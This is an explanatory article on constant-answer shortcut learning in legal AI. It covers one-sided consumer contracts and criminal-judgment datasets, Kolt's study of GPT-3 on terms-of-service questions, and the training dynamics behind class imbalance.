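# Shortcut learning from one-sided legal text: when a model gives the usual answer instead of reading the document

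## What is a constant-answer shortcut, and why might legal text teach one?

A constant-answer shortcut is a machine-learning model's habit, learned from its training data, of giving the same answer, or the answer that favours the same party, whatever the document contains. Models are likely to learn this habit from legal text because companies write most consumer contracts and most published criminal judgments end in conviction. A model trained on such text can score well by naming the party that usually wins, but its mistakes then affect the people whose contract or case is unusual.

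Suppose a customer pays for a year of a music service, wants to cancel six days later, and asks two models whether the company has to return the money. Under the contract, anyone who cancels within fourteen days of payment gets a full refund. One model finds that term, compares six days with fourteen, and answers yes. The other answers no because it always answers in the company's favor. If the customer had instead signed a rival company's contract, under which all payments are final, both models would correctly answer no, and their answers wouldn't show which one had used the contract.

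In an invented example where 90% of such contracts refuse refunds, a model that always answers in the company's favor is right 90% of the time. A model that reads every contract but misreads one in eight is right 87.5% of the time, so accuracy alone would rank it below the model that ignores the contracts.

In machine learning, the label of an example is its correct answer, here "yes" or "no", which a person has usually supplied. The prior is how likely an answer is before anyone opens the document, so in the invented case the prior for "no" is 90 percent. The majority-class baseline is the score a model gets by always giving the most common label, which is also 90 percent here. A model with 91 percent accuracy therefore gets only one more answer right in every hundred than a model that always answers "no".

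Language models usually learn in two stages, and the training data can be one-sided at either stage. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict words across a very large body of text, without marking answers to legal questions as right or wrong. That text may include thousands of contracts in which most sentences about refunds refuse them. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on labeled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about contracts, and the correct answer may be "no" for question after question.

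The constant answer is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by relying on a pattern in its training data instead of learning the task its developer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models, but fail under harder conditions such as real use. The constant answer is about as simple as a shortcut can get, since it doesn't depend on any feature of the document.

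### A constant answer, a lean and a correct answer

If a model sides with the company three times in a row, an observer can't yet tell why. All three contracts may have favoured the company, in which case the answers are correct and their repetition is not a fault. For example, if a contract says all payments are final, "no refund" is the correct answer, and a model that softened it would mislead the customer.

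A model with the constant-answer shortcut would have given the same three answers even if someone had rewritten the clauses, because the wording has no effect on its output. A model with a lean falls between this model and one that reads the clauses faithfully. It favors the usual answer but can give a different one when the wording is clear enough to overcome the lean.

Suppose again that nine contracts refuse a refund for every one that grants it, so the prior odds of a refund are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies those odds by how many times more often the contract's wording occurs in contracts that grant refunds than in contracts that refuse them. If the wording is murky and only three times as common in contracts that grant refunds, the odds become 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance, and a model that follows Bayes' rule answers no. If the wording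 is plain and a hundred times as common, the odds become 100 to 9, about 92 percent, and the model answers yes. A model with the constant-answer shortcut behaves as though this ratio were 1 for every sentence, so its odds stay at 1 to 9.

A lean toward the usual answer is not always a mistake. Where the wording is ambiguous, guessing the usual answer produces the most correct answers over many contracts, and a human lawyer in a hurry does much the same. It hurts customers whose contracts are more generous than usual but badly drafted. The lean becomes an error when it is stronger than the facts warrant. Suppose the true odds that a contract grants a refund are 1 to 9, and the model reads a sentence that is thirty times as common in contracts that grant refunds as in those that don't. The odds are now 30 to 9 in the customer's favour, but a model that started from 1 to 50 only gets to 30 to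 50, so it still answers no.

Only contracts with the unusual answer can distinguish the faithful reader, the leaning model and the constant model. All three give the usual answer, no, on a contract under which payments are final.

### The word "no" belongs to neither party

A model that always answers "no" has a different habit from one that always favours the company, even though both ignore the document. The answer to both "Can I get a refund?" and "Can the company charge me without my consent?" can be "no", but that answer favours the company in the first case and the consumer in the second. Counting how often a model answers "no" therefore doesn't measure how often it favours the company.

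| Question | Model that always answers "no" | Model that always favours the company |
|---|---|---|
| Can I get a refund? | "No", which favours the company | "No" |
| Can the company charge me without my consent? | "No", which favours the consumer | "Yes" |
| Does the company need my consent before it charges me? | "No", which favours the company | "No" |

The last two rows ask about the same right in different words. A model that always answers "no" favours the company in only one of them, while a model that always favours the company has to change its answer between them. Both models would give the same answers on a test made up entirely of questions like the one about refunds, so a researcher who used such a test might blame the training contracts for what was only a tendency to answer "no". A careful researcher has to record both the answer word and the party it favours. Questions that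 favour nobody, such as which email address to write to, should be counted separately.

### Who drafts the contract

The most obvious reason for one-sided legal text is that one party drafts it. Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, describe online platforms' terms of service as documents that the providers draft unilaterally. A customer can accept them or leave. Such terms probably favour the company, but measuring how much requires a neutral contract for comparison, and the surveys differ in what they use.

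Marotta-Wurgler (2007), in *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, measured the net bias of 647 software licences relative to default rules, the rules that the law applies when a contract is silent. The measure covered terms on acceptance, scope, transfer, warranties, liability, maintenance and support, and conflict resolution. Almost all the licences favoured the software company on balance. Larger firms offered more one-sided terms, as did younger firms once she controlled for size. Business buyers got much the same terms as the general public.

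The bias is a net measure, so a licence that removes five default rights and grants two extra ones leans towards the company overall, even though two questions about it have answers that favour the buyer. It measures departure from the default rules rather than unfairness, so a licence that merely repeated a harsh default rule would count as neutral.

European researchers have applied a different standard, the European Union's 1993 directive on consumer contracts. Under the directive, a term the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights to the consumer's detriment. Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022), in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, applied that test to the terms of 100 online services, including Amazon, Netflix and Airbnb. Legal experts graded the relevant clauses as clearly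 fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Potentially or clearly unfair limits on the provider's liability appeared in 98 of the 100 documents. Clauses that let the provider change the contract or the service on its own appeared in 97, clauses on unilateral termination in 93 and clauses on removing users' content in 83. Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator before or instead of a court, appeared in only 43.

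The clauses that Lagioia and colleagues reproduce also show how much companies' lawyers borrow wording. The 2017 terms of Airbnb and of Academia.edu, a site for sharing research papers, both exclude liability for "any incidental, special, exemplary or consequential damages". The surrounding sentences match almost word for word, apart from the company's name and its term for its service. A model pretrained on both documents is therefore trained on nearly the same company-friendly sentence twice.

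More recent American surveys have reached similar findings. Boyack's *Abuse of Contract* (2025) examined the online terms of 100 companies in six sectors, from retail to travel, for four categories of provision: changes to how disputes are resolved, limits on the company's liability, limits on what a winning customer can recover, and advance permission for the company to change the terms. The overwhelming majority of the contracts contained provisions from more than one category. Boyack takes this uniformity as evidence against some scholars' argument that competition would restrain such terms. The uniformity also matters for a model's training, because it leaves few counterexamples in which firms offer generous terms.

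Newman and Sawicki (2026) extended this work to generative AI in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. Their assistants collected the terms of 86 products in the first half of 2025, and at least two people coded each set. Seventy-five sets require the user to indemnify the provider, meaning to cover its losses if certain claims arise. Only two, those of Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promise in some circumstances to indemnify the user when the system's output infringes someone else's copyright. The split was closer for arbitration clauses, which appeared in 51 percent of the contracts (66 percent in Boyack's sample), and for class action waivers, which appeared in 47 percent (65 percent in Boyack's).

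Lagioia and colleagues chose major services, and Newman and Sawicki started from a list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Neither sample represents every contract that consumers sign. The two American surveys also looked for particular kinds of troublesome term, so they show how common those terms are but little about the rest of the document. Hoffman and Swedloff (2025) argue that scholars still cannot answer basic questions about boilerplate that defeats liability, including how common it is and whether it deters people from suing. "Pro-company" is therefore best taken to describe whose rights a provision favours on paper, not whether it makes the company money.

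### Which cases are published, and who tells the facts

Criminal judgments are one-sided for a different reason. Researchers can collect only the cases that are public. CAIL2018, a popular collection of Chinese criminal cases, pairs a description of the facts with details of the judgment, such as the charge. In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared it with five other collections for the same kind of task and found no "not guilty" label in any of them. They attribute this to the collections' use of publicly available cases, all of which ended in a guilty verdict.

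CAIL2018 is more one-sided than anything in the contract surveys, where even for liability clauses two documents in a hundred had the less common answer. In CAIL2018 the prior for guilt is 100 percent, so a majority-class baseline that always predicts guilt is never wrong. The model also cannot predict an acquittal, because its list of possible answers does not include one. Zhang and colleagues report that models therefore charge every defendant, including one who acted in self-defence.

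A model with this shortcut may still use the facts to choose between charges such as theft and intentional injury, and the models that Zhang and colleagues discuss do this with impressive accuracy. The shortcut affects only the prior question of whether there was a crime at all, which the model always answers the same way. Whether a model uses the document therefore has to be tested separately for each question, and a high score on charges is not evidence that the model uses the facts to decide guilt.

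Acquittals may be missing because courts rarely acquit, because authorities publish acquittals less often, or because the people who built the collections kept only cases with a charge to predict. We cannot tell which from the missing label alone. The effect on a model trained on the collection is the same, but a researcher who hopes to repair the collection would need to know whether there are real acquittals to add.

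The description of the facts can also favour one side, because whoever writes it chooses the wording. Suppose a man leaves a railway station with a stranger's suitcase. A court that has decided to convict him will write that he took the suitcase and walked out. Before the trial, his lawyer would have written that he picked up a suitcase that looked like his own. Both accounts fit the station's camera footage. The collections that Zhang and colleagues examined consist of decided cases, so courts that already knew the verdict may well have shaped the descriptions. A model that learns from them would then see few cases described as the defence would describe them. This is an inference from how courts produce judgments, and the size of the effect can't be measured by counting verdicts.

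### Why one-sided documents need not have one-sided answers

The correct answer to a question about a contract depends on the question as well as the document, and none of the surveys of contracts counted questions. Concluding from these surveys that the correct answers mostly favour companies therefore requires a separate argument.

In the European data, the constant answer that scores best depends on the question. Of the 100 documents, 98 contained a potentially unfair limit on liability, so a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a document contains such a limit scores 98 percent. But Lagioia and colleagues' experts flagged only 2,346 of the 21,063 sentences, or 11.1 percent, as potentially or clearly unfair, so when the question is whether a given sentence is unfair, always answering "no" scores 88.9 percent. The unflagged sentences do not all favour consumers. Many sentences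 in a contract favour nobody, and others may favour the company without violating European law.

Panarelli and colleagues used a larger version of this collection, with 142 sets of terms and 37,895 sentences. Of these sentences, 3,556 concern one of nine types of clause that the experts tracked, and 3,049 of those are labelled unfair. Once a model has recognised that a sentence belongs to one of the nine types, it can therefore always answer "unfair" and be correct about 86 percent of the time. For five types, including unilateral change and unilateral termination, the annotation rules count every clause as at least potentially unfair, so a model can label these clauses correctly just by recognising their type.

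For jurisdiction clauses, which set the court that will hear a dispute, the topic alone does not determine the label. The experts labelled 180 of the 218 clauses unfair and 38 fair, depending on whether the consumer would have to go to court away from home. A model has to work out where the court is to apply this test. However, a model that labels every jurisdiction clause unfair would be wrong only on the 38 fair ones, so only those clauses can distinguish it from a model that reads them correctly.

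Newman and Sawicki's counts allow a similar exercise with questions a user might really ask. The right-hand column below shows how a hypothetical model that always favours the provider would score if asked each question once for each of the 86 contracts.

| Question | What the contracts provide | Score of a model that always favours the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Will the provider cover me if the output infringes a copyright? | 2 promise to, in some circumstances | 98% |
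| Can the provider make me cover its losses from certain claims? | 75 include such a clause | 87% |
| Does the contract contain an arbitration clause? | 51% do | 51% |
| Do I own any copyright in the output? | 57 give ownership to the user | at most 34% |

Newman and Sawicki judge this one industry's contracts to be restrictive and one-sided on the whole, yet the imaginary model's scores on them range from 98 percent down to 34 or less, depending on the question. A tester could therefore conclude that the model understood contracts very well after asking only about indemnity, or that it was hopeless after asking only about ownership, when it had answered without reading any of the contracts. The correct answer can also depend on details the question leaves out. Many of the arbitration clauses exempt disputes over intellectual property, so the answer to "Do I have to go to arbitration?" can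 change with the subject of the dispute.

Someone who suspects a model of favouring companies therefore has to count correct answers question by question and note which party each one favours. The legal scholar Noam Kolt investigated that suspicion by testing how GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, answered questions about websites' terms of service.

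## Did GPT-3 favour companies when it read their terms of service?

GPT-3 answered 84 percent of questions correctly when the relevant term favoured the company, and 60 percent when it favoured the consumer. Kolt reported these figures in *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2022) and concluded that the model "might contain an anti-consumer bias". The figures show that GPT-3 did not give the same answer to every question. It is less clear whether it favoured companies more than the contracts justified, because the gap is based on 45 questions and could have causes other than bias.

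GPT-3 is also an old model, released by OpenAI in June 2020. Kolt's abstract for the We Robot conference (2021) already mentioned the model's poor performance on terms that favour consumers.

### The 200 questions

In November 2020 Kolt collected the terms of service of 20 of the most-visited websites in the United States, including Google, Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, and wrote ten yes/no questions about each. One question asks whether a user can sue Zoom in a small claims court (yes), and another whether opening an Instagram account requires a real name (no). Because the questions were new, GPT-3 could not have memorised their answers during pretraining, though it had probably seen many of the terms.

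GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, too few for a whole contract, so Kolt gave it an excerpt averaging about 450 words, followed by the question. The prompt began "I am a highly intelligent legal question answering bot" and stated that the answer would be yes or no. Kolt asked each question once, with output randomness set to the minimum. In four cases the model produced the company's name instead of an answer, and Kolt counted whichever of "yes" and "no" it had ranked higher.

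GPT-3 got 154 of the 200 questions right, or 77 percent. The correct answer was "no" for 110 of them, so always answering "no" (the majority-class baseline) would score 55 percent. Kolt also asked all the questions without the excerpts (an input-withheld baseline), and GPT-3 got 121 right, or 60.5 percent. It got 33 more right with the excerpts, a gain of 16.5 points, which is good evidence that it used them at least some of the time.

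Kolt then sorted the questions by which party the relevant provision favoured. YouTube's terms disclaim responsibility for links to other sites, which favours the company. The New York Times promises not to charge users without their prior agreement, which favours the consumer. Yahoo's minimum age favours neither. Of the 200 questions, 110 were pro-company, 45 pro-consumer and 45 neutral. (The 110 pro-company questions are not the same as the 110 whose answer is "no".)

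| The provision favours | Questions | GPT-3 correct | Accuracy | Approximate 95% range | A model that always favours the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 110 | 92 | 84% | 77–91% | 100% |
| The consumer | 45 | 27 | 60% | 46–74% | 0% |
| Neither | 45 | 35 | 78% | 66–90% | no defined answer |

The counts of correct answers are calculated here from Kolt's percentages. Kolt's appendix gives the same three fractions, but with the pro-company and neutral ones swapped. The ranges are also calculated here. If the 45 pro-consumer questions were a random sample of the questions a consumer might ask, the standard error of the 60 percent score would be the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 45, or about 7.3 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 46 to 74 percent.

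By the same method, the 24-point gap between pro-company and pro-consumer questions could be from about 8 to 40 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 18-point gap between pro-consumer and neutral questions is less certain, because it amounts to only eight questions and its range runs from just below zero to about 37 points.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the questions come in groups of ten about the same contract and one lawyer wrote and classified all of them. Kolt acknowledges that other lawyers might answer or classify some differently. Moving just three of the pro-consumer questions that GPT-3 got wrong into the neutral category would have cut the gap between those two categories from 18 points to 9.

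### Why this is a lean and not a constant answer

GPT-3 got 27 of the 45 questions right where the correct answer favoured the consumer, so it did not always favour the company.

GPT-3 gave wrong answers to 18 questions about terms that protect the consumer and 18 about terms that protect the company. A wrong answer about a term that protects one side usually favours the other. If that holds for all 36 wrong answers, GPT-3 gave 110 answers that favoured the company (92 right and 18 wrong) and 45 that favoured the consumer. The answer key has the same split, so over the whole test GPT-3's answers favoured companies no more often than the terms themselves did.

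GPT-3 still missed a much larger share of the pro-consumer questions (40 percent) than of the pro-company ones (16 percent). If it had no lean and found both kinds equally hard, about 10 of its 36 mistakes would have been on pro-consumer questions and about 26 on pro-company ones. A lean towards the usual answer would produce the higher miss rate on pro-consumer questions.

GPT-3's lean towards companies may not have been excessive. Even a model that expected pro-company terms exactly as often as they appear in these contracts would miss a larger share of the pro-consumer terms than of the pro-company ones when the wording was unclear. Customers who rely on such a model to learn about their rights could still be misinformed.

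The overall score also doesn't show how close GPT-3 came to a model that ignores the contract. GPT-3 correctly answered 119 of the 155 questions where the provision favoured one side. A model that could tell from each question which answer suited the company, and always gave it, would have got 110 right. The 55 percent baseline doesn't show this either, because it is based on the answer words, not on which party each answer favours. Balanced accuracy separates the two models much better, with 72 percent for GPT-3 and 50 percent for the model that always favours the company.

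GPT-3's errors may reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than a tendency to favour companies. Kolt breaks the results down by party, not by answer word, so the totals can't show which explanation is right. But the published examples of confident mistakes include both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, so a tendency to answer "no" can't explain all of them.

One of these examples is the question "Are there any potential exceptions which would allow me to copy a Disney product?" GPT-3 answered "no", but the correct answer is "yes" because the terms allow copying with Disney's consent. A model could easily make this mistake without reading the terms, or by reading the general ban on copying and overlooking the exception.

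Another question was whether Instructure, an education software company, can back up a user's data without asking. GPT-3 answered "yes", and the correct answer is "no". Kolt counts this as an anti-consumer mistake because the terms require the user's consent, but also says the classification is debatable, since many customers would welcome a backup.

### Confident mistakes

GPT-3 assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Kolt could measure its confidence as well as its accuracy. If it gave "yes" a probability of 43 percent and "no" 29 percent, Kolt recorded the probability of the chosen answer (43), its lead over the other answer (14) and the ratio between the two probabilities (about 1.5). Kolt then made each score positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, so a confident mistake scored lower than a hesitant one.

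On the first measure, the average score was 25.0 for pro-company questions, 22.7 for neutral ones and 6.6 for pro-consumer ones. Six of the ten worst scores were on pro-consumer questions, although these made up less than a quarter of the test.

Perhaps the pro-consumer questions differed in some other way that made them harder. To check, Kolt ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. It allowed for four:

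- whether the question named the company
- how long the excerpt was
- how readable the excerpt was
- how closely the question's wording matched the passage that answered it

With the four factors included, pro-consumer questions still scored 17.0 points below neutral ones on the first measure, with a standard error of 5.9. Without them, the difference between the two averages is 16.1 points, so the factors explain none of the gap. The shortfall was statistically significant on all three measures. This is stronger evidence of a difference from neutral questions than the raw accuracy figures provide, because the model was confident in its mistakes.

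GPT-3 did not do correspondingly better on pro-company questions. It scored about the same on them as on neutral questions by the first two measures, and significantly worse by the ratio. The regression therefore suggests a particular weakness on terms that help consumers. However, all its factors together explain only about a tenth of the variation, and Kolt warns that factors outside the regression could change the result.

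Naming the company in the question raised GPT-3's score by 14.6 points on the first measure. Kolt thinks the name probably helped GPT-3 draw on what it had learned about that company in pretraining. If so, some of its correct answers came partly from memory, which could be out of date if the company had since changed its terms.

Across all 200 questions, GPT-3's confidence had a weak but statistically significant correlation with its accuracy, between 0.21 and 0.26 depending on the measure. On the pro-consumer questions alone, Kolt found no significant correlation and concluded that the model was not well calibrated there. A user who threw out the hesitant answers would then have no reason to expect the remaining ones about consumer rights to be more reliable.

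But 45 questions are too few to show that the correlation was absent. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, and even the correlations found in the full test would have fallen short of that.

### The same questions in harder English

Kolt also rewrote all 200 questions in more formal language without changing their substance. "Am I allowed to be paid for writing a Wikipedia article" became a question about whether contributors may "receive payment in respect of their contributions". This raised the questions' reading level from eighth grade to twelfth grade on a standard readability formula. Accuracy fell from 77 to 68.5 percent, a drop Kolt rounds to "nearly ten" points.

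Kolt takes this as a sign that GPT-3 was highly sensitive to wording. Without the contract excerpts, the change in wording lowered accuracy from 60.5 to 54.5 percent, which is no better than answering "no" every time. The benefit of seeing the contract shrank only from 16.5 points to 14, so most of the lost accuracy came from GPT-3 doing worse with the question alone.

The length and readability of the excerpts made no detectable difference. Kolt found this puzzling and suggested that the question mattered more because it came last in the prompt, just before the word GPT-3 had to predict.

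### Three explanations for the gap

GPT-3 may have learned from its training data to favour companies, which is the explanation closest to shortcut learning. Web pages made up 82 percent of that data and probably included many one-sided terms of service. Kolt couldn't check how many such contracts the data contained, because OpenAI had not published it.

Alternatively, the bias could have come from the prompt. The sentence that answers a pro-consumer question favours the consumer, but it may sit among several hundred words that favour the company. Those words could have pushed GPT-3 towards the company's answer even if pretraining had left it with no preference. In that case, GPT-3 would have failed to pick out the right sentence, and a user might reduce the bias by supplying a shorter excerpt.

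GPT-3 may also have had no preference for either party, and the pro-consumer questions may simply have been harder. Consumer rights often take the form of exceptions, as in the Disney example, and exceptions are easy to miss. The contracts scholar David Hoffman suggested to Kolt that courts may have tested pro-company terms more often, which would have led companies to write those terms more clearly. The regression can't rule this out because it used the readability of each excerpt as a whole. The difference might lie in a single question or clause, and readability formulas don't work on those. It is a serious possibility, since a change of style alone lowered GPT-3's score by 8.5 points in the rewording test.

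All three explanations predict lower accuracy on pro-consumer questions, and more than one could be true. Kolt says the study cannot determine which is correct. GPT-3's accuracy on each category without the excerpts would have helped, but Kolt gives that baseline only for all 200 questions together. If the gap was already there without the excerpts, the surrounding text can't have caused all of it. If the gap appeared only with them, pretraining would be a weaker explanation on its own. A difference in question difficulty could produce either pattern, so a researcher would also need questions matched for difficulty, or pairs of contracts that differ only in the term at issue.

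### What happened to the questions afterwards

Kolt's questions became part of *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a much larger test with 162 legal tasks for language models, to which Kolt contributed. Its consumer-contracts task contains the 200 questions and the reworded versions. The task description covers the rewording but doesn't mention the division into pro-company, pro-consumer and neutral questions, and the results give each model a single score for the whole task.

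Some 2023 models did very well. A version of Flan, a family of Google models fine-tuned on a wide range of tasks, scored 93.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 68.1 with 13 billion parameters and 63.5 with 7 billion. Several others scored below 50, and two versions of the BLOOM model scored below 1. Guessing on a yes/no test would score much higher than that, so these models probably failed to produce a usable "yes" or "no". The scores aren't strictly comparable with Kolt's 77 percent, because the prompts differed.

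Other scores in the same results suggest that models sometimes give constant answers. The smaller LLaMA-2 scored exactly 50.0 on ten of the fourteen tasks that ask whether a contract excerpt supports a given statement. A model that always gives the same answer gets that score when "yes" and "no" count equally. But the smaller LLaMA-2 scored 63.5 on the consumer-contracts task, so a model may well give a constant answer to one kind of contract question and not to another.

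A high score on the consumer-contracts task limits how large an accuracy gap between the parties can be, but it doesn't exclude one. A model that gets 93 percent of Kolt's original 200 questions right makes 14 mistakes. If all 14 were on the 45 pro-consumer questions, its accuracy would be 69 percent on those and 100 percent on the rest. The possible gap becomes small only when the overall score is close to 100 percent. At 99 percent, a model makes two mistakes, so it must get at least 43 of the pro-consumer questions right.

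No one appears to have published such a breakdown for any model since GPT-3, and recent scores on the task as a whole are hard to find. Researchers still train models on questions of this type. *Synthetic Data RL* (2025) includes a task in which a model reads a passage from a consumer contract and answers yes or no. *LegalDrill* (2026) trains small models to reason about contracts and has a second model mark each response "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing it with the correct answer. These grades don't record whether a mistake favoured the company or the consumer, so they wouldn't show whether a model leaned towards companies throughout its training.

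The missing analysis would take little work, since the questions and answers are public and someone would only have to mark which party each of the 200 answers favours. Results from newer models would need careful interpretation, though. Kolt wrote new questions so that GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers, but they have since been published, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen them and might give the right pro-consumer answer without reading the terms. New questions about current contracts would be a better test. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-3, so its 60 percent result is a poor guide to how they would do.

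The nearest recent evidence comes from a different task. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it. Ordinary readers recovered the term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and the models 88 percent. The models were nearly perfect when the term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when it was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

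That 60 percent measures something different from GPT-3's accuracy on pro-consumer questions, which happens to be the same figure. An unusual term in a negotiated contract may favour either side. More importantly, the models had to predict a term they weren't given, so it was sensible to rely on what is usual, whereas GPT-3 was given the relevant term. Arbel and Hoffman show that recent models have strong and mostly accurate expectations about what contracts contain. They also show that these expectations give way to some extent, because the models' predictions changed when other terms in the deal were rewritten. They did not test whether a model's expectations can override a term it can read.

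## Why does training settle on the usual answer?

Training settles on the usual answer because it is the quickest thing to learn from one-sided data, and learning it removes much of the model's error. Most networks then learn to use the document as well, but they can fail to do so if the data has too few unusual answers or training is too short. Even a network that has learned to use the document may fall back on the usual answer when a document is unfamiliar.

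### How much a model can gain without reading

During fine-tuning, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For questions with a fixed set of answers, developers usually use cross-entropy loss. On a single example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 nats if that probability is 1, 0.693 nats if it is one half, and 2.303 nats if it is one tenth. The loss on a whole collection is the average over its examples.

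Suppose a model has to give "no" the same probability, q, for every contract, and "no" is correct for a fraction p of them. Its average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. The best constant prediction is therefore the answer's frequency in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues call this prediction the optimal constant solution in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) and give the same result for any number of possible answers.

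In the invented collection where 90 percent of contracts refuse refunds, a model that starts at fifty-fifty has a loss of 0.693. If it moves to 90 percent "no" for every contract, the loss falls to 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325. This removes more than half of the loss without using any of the contracts' text. Reading every contract perfectly could reduce the loss by only the remaining 0.325. The model still gives "yes" a 10 percent probability, but a user who sees only the likelier answer sees "no" every time.

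| Share of examples with the usual answer | Loss at fifty-fifty | Loss with the best constant prediction, which is the most that reading can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 98%, as for limits on liability in the European survey | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| 100%, as for guilt in CAIL2018 | 0.693 | 0 |

The training program changes the model in proportion to how far each prediction was from the correct answer. When the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, every contract pushes it by 0.5. In a hundred contracts, the 90 refusals push it towards "no" by a total of 45, and the 10 refunds push it back by 5. Once the model gives "no" a 90 percent probability, each refusal pushes it by only 0.1, a fifth of the original amount, while each refund pushes it by 0.9. Both totals are then 9, so they cancel.

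Training continues after that point because the two groups of contracts contain different words. A simple model might have one adjustable weight for each phrase. If "all payments are final" appears in every refusal and nowhere else, the push to connect it with "no" has dropped from 45 to 9. If "full refund" appears in every contract that grants one and nowhere else, the push to connect it with "yes" has risen from 5 to 9. In a balanced collection of the same size, each push would start at 25. Training still pushes the model to learn what the words mean, but more weakly than that, and half of the push comes from ten contracts.

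### The usual answer comes first

This arithmetic shows that the constant answer is worth learning, but not that networks learn it first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether both networks and people learn it first. Their main task had eight inputs, each with several correct labels. Some labels belonged to many inputs and others to only one, so a learner who knew nothing about the inputs would do best by favouring the common labels.

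They began with linear networks, which only multiply and add, and gave them bias terms. A bias term is a number that a network adds to its result whatever the input is, so it can easily store a constant answer. At first all eight inputs produced nearly the same output, which moved towards the average of the labels. The outputs separated only later. Linear networks without bias terms also learned the task, but they skipped this phase of near-constant output.

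Rubruck and colleagues proved why the constant is learned first. A linear network learns the strongest pattern in its data fastest. Every example shares the fixed input that feeds the bias term, so the strongest pattern is the link between the average input and the average label. The proof requires a certain symmetry in the data. The main task has this symmetry, but real collections have it only approximately. The result doesn't depend on starting the bias terms at zero. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) gives a rough analysis of a linear classifier in which the bias soon reaches a value set by the balance between the classes, wherever it began.

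Larger networks behaved the same way. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a common type of image model, on handwritten digits, small photographs, and celebrity faces with 40 attributes to recognise. One test used only two digits, with one twice as common as the other. In each case, the outputs approached the constant solution early in training, with cross-entropy as well as squared error.

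Removing the bias terms from these image models did not remove the constant phase, because the images had so much in common that the shared part could act as a bias term. When the researchers moved each kind of digit to its own region of a larger picture, so that different digits no longer overlapped, the early pull towards the constant disappeared. Contracts overlap a great deal, since companies' lawyers copy one another's clauses almost word for word. The study did not test text, but if the result carries over, models trained on contracts would be very prone to a constant phase.

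In the human experiment, ten people spent about an hour a day for three days learning which plants went with which planet, repeating any trial they got wrong until they got it right. Early on, they chose the most common plants too often, including for planets where those plants were wrong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Rubruck and colleagues can't say whether people do this for the same reason as networks, and the comparison is only qualitative. Choosing the most common plants is also sensible before one knows anything about the planets.

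### When training moves on

All of these learners eventually got past the constant phase. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) studied why networks learn the rarer answer later. They trained a network on data with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other. Within the first pass through the data, its accuracy rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare one. The network began to learn the rare class only when the common class contributed little to the weight updates.

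Their mathematics treats the push from each class as an arrow. A small training step lowers the loss on both classes only if the cosine of the angle between the arrows is greater than −1/C, where C is the length of the common class's arrow divided by the length of the rare class's. If the arrows are equally long, any angle below 180 degrees works. If the ratio is 9, the angle has to be below about 96 degrees, so even a mild conflict makes the model worse on the rare class. In the refund example, the two pushes on the constant part of the model start at a ratio of 45 to 5 and reach 9 to 9 at the constant answer, so the refund contracts have little influence until then.

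In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) timed the stages of learning. They trained a small image network on 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. It could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn the rare distinctions, relative to the common ones, grows with the square root of the imbalance, so they take about three times as long at 10 to 1 and ten times as long at 100 to 1. By analogy, a model trained on criminal judgments with only a handful of acquittals might learn to separate theft from assault well before it learned anything about innocence.

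Even after this delay, the model often doesn't learn the rare answer properly. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked networks as they trained on 30 imbalanced datasets. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99 percent within three epochs, while in most datasets accuracy on the rare class first fell to zero. The networks later fitted nearly all the rare training examples, but generally recognised fewer of the rare cases in the test data. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the rare training examples, learning details that did not carry over to new ones.

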